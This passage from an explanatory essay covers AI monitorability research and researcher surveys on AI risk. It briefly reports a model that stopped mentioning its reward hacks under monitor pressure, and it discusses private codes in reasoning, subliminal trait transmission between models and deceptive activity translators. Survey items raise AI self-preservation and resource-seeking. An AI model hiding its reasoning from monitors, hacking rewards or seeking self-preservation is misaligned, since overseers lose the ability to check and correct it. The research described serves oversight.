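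In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,500 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at intermediate ranks, and that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

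The effect also depended on details of the prompt. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the model as Qwen. When the test included the same instruction, students at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers. With no instruction, they did so in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without the training.

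This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for agents to pass something on deliberately. It could still happen by accident, since developers do use LoRA and often test a model with the prompt they trained it on. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

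### Repairing and translating the reasoning

Some researchers think developers can train models to reason more readably. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this as mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose that, without the reasoning, a reader would give even odds that an answer will be unsafe, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict with 90% confidence whether it will be unsafe, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

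The method never shows the model a monitor's verdict, so it avoids the kind of pressure that made Google's model stop mentioning its hacks. Bakker and Anwar's team tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model was trained to be brief, and monitoring improved for all three. In the earlier formula, their reward makes *r* positive, or close to it. A private code could also be informative about an answer, so the reward doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. It is also unclear how much the method would help with a model that hardly needs to write.

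The other reply is that people could read the internal numbers directly. Jack Lindsey was hopeful about this when he described his team's priorities at Anthropic in December 2026. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's workings completely, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring models in use. If the tools continue to improve, latent reasoning would be less of a threat, because monitors would no longer depend on what a model writes. But the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, made a similar point in a post quoted by The Stack, writing that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

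A translator of internal activity could also produce descriptions that are fluent but wrong. Andreas and colleagues raised the same problem in their work on neuralese, where a translator rewarded only for the listener's actions can learn to give false descriptions. A supervisor who can't read the vectors can't check the translation against them. In the laboratory, researchers can test a translator by training a model to have a particular goal and seeing whether the translator reports it, but a goal that nobody deliberately trained into the model may be harder to find.

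## Surveys: what AI researchers think of the argument

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked machine-learning researchers about Russell's version of the argument in several surveys. Katja Grace, who raised the thermostat objection described earlier, leads the surveys. The published results date from 2016, 2022 and 2023, so they predate the current generation of AI agents.

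### Russell's argument in the questionnaire

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording, which stayed the same in the later waves. Respondents read an extract from Russell's 2014 remarks. It begins with the premise that the main concern is a machine's "ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness, and then lists two problems: the machine's utility function may not match human values, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources. The extract ends with the remark about unconstrained variables and the reference to King Midas. Respondents then chose one of five answers to the question, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

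The table combines results from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In the first two waves, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and paid respondents $50. Only some respondents in each wave received the question about Russell (1,322 in 2023).

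| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses to the survey | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

The share who rejected the problem fell from 30% to 18% and then to 14%. The share who called it at least very important rose from 39% to 58%, then fell to 54% because fewer people chose the top answer. The wider sample probably doesn't explain that drop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample wherever the two were compared. But each wave drew a new sample,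 so the rise after 2016 may be due as much to newcomers as to researchers changing their minds.

Many respondents in 2016 seem to have thought the problem could be left for later. That year, 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it more valuable. By 2023 these shares were 30% and 31%. The share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in both later surveys.

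### What agreement with Russell means

Respondents could give only one answer about the extract, so they couldn't show that they accepted the King Midas part but doubted that machines will seek resources. Another question from 2023 suggests that many researchers hold this mixed view. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave every trait at least an even chance except "take actions to attain power".

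The extract also doesn't mention extinction. Its warning that the solution a machine finds "may be highly undesirable" would apply even to a social media feed that makes people angry. The answers are therefore better evidence that researchers accept the second step of the indifference claim (that optimisation sacrifices what the objective omits) than that they expect a catastrophe. The format may also have encouraged agreement, since respondents read no counterargument and three of the five answers began with "Yes".

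In 2023, 55% of the respondents who were asked about other people's concerns over future risks from AI said those concerns were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This view is compatible with thinking that Russell had identified a very important problem, if the misunderstandings were about killer robots with minds of their own.

Only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

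These results are good evidence that specialists find Russell's argument credible, so it is hard to dismiss as a view only outsiders hold. They can't establish that the argument is sound. The truth of the omitted-features theorem doesn't depend on researchers' opinions, and a survey can't settle how closely real systems match the theorem's assumptions.

### Estimates of extinction

Survey respondents also gave the probabilities in the next table. For the first row, they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other rows cover three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one version.

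| Outcome | Median (mean), 2022 | Median (mean), 2023 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| The same, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |

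The second and last rows can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, and it can't be more probable than all of them together. When the same inconsistency appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, since different people answered each version of the question, or that a more specific story might have seemed more likely. Noise is a poor explanation for the 2023 results, because with samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than one time in a hundred.

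Other changes in wording had much larger effects. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but wording affects their answers too. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116.

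Answers varied widely around the 5% median. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. In 2023, the share who put it at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51% across the four questions.

None of the survey questions separates indifference from other causes of catastrophe. The phrase "future AI advances" could cover a war fought with AI weapons or a virus that terrorists designed with a chatbot. The version about control is closest to the indifference claim, but it would also cover a system that hated people.

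### Who answered

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not reply. Of the respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That is roughly 1,560 people, or 8.5% of everyone contacted. Saying that most AI researchers hold this view requires assuming that those who didn't reply think much like those who did.

Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, gives several reasons to think that worried researchers did not skew the result. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Her best argument is that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents had no obvious reason to take part out of concern.

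Among those who had thought a lot about the subject, the median was 9%. Their estimates may reflect what they learned, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. In the 2023 paper, one table shows 71% of this group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but another gives the group's median for that outcome as 5%. They can't both be correct, so the 71% figure needs caution.

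AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who hadn't replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Seniority seems to have made little difference to opinion, although the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance fell to 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field. These checks can't show whether, among researchers with similar careers, those who thought the subject silly were less likely to reply.

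*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a talk at Harvard University gave a mean probability of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience being self-selected, but the organisers also asked a slightly different question, more than two years after the researchers were surveyed.

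### Whether sceptics know the argument

Russell's extract describes instrumental convergence without naming it, so the AI Impacts surveys don't show how many researchers already knew the idea. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning how well they knew various terms. He had emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors.

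| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a basic idea in the theory of machine learning) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a type of statistical model) | 41% |

According to Field's abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some respondents accepted the idea without knowing its name. Their unfamiliarity with the term is also less striking when compared with the last two rows, which cover ordinary technical terms.

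People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

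The evidence for that explanation is thin. Only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, so the 12-point gap amounts to roughly three people. The correlation between knowing the term and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced much of the correlation.

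Field also ran a small experiment in which he assigned each person at random to read one of four texts, including Russell's remarks and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and then repeated the questions about risk. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but their opinions hardly changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect Russell's explanation to have had more effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

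Despite these disagreements, 77% of Field's respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### More recent opinion

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its baseline for researchers when it asked 241 language models the extinction question. Grace compares her work with a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of only 4%.

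Individual researchers have given much higher figures in public. Klainerman (2026) collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. These researchers know current systems well, but they volunteered their views, so their statements don't show what a typical colleague thinks.

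### The forecasting record

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI and have no special skill at forecasting. The respondents' forecasts have also shifted abruptly. In the 2016 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved only to 2060 in the 2022 survey, but then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so the pace of progress had probably surprised many respondents.

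Respondents who misjudged the pace of AI progress were not necessarily too optimistic about human survival, which also depends on what AI systems will want and how well people can control them. Forecasts of extinction are also much harder to test than forecasts of progress. If humanity survives the next ten years, that will be only slight evidence for an estimate of 0.1% over one of 5%.
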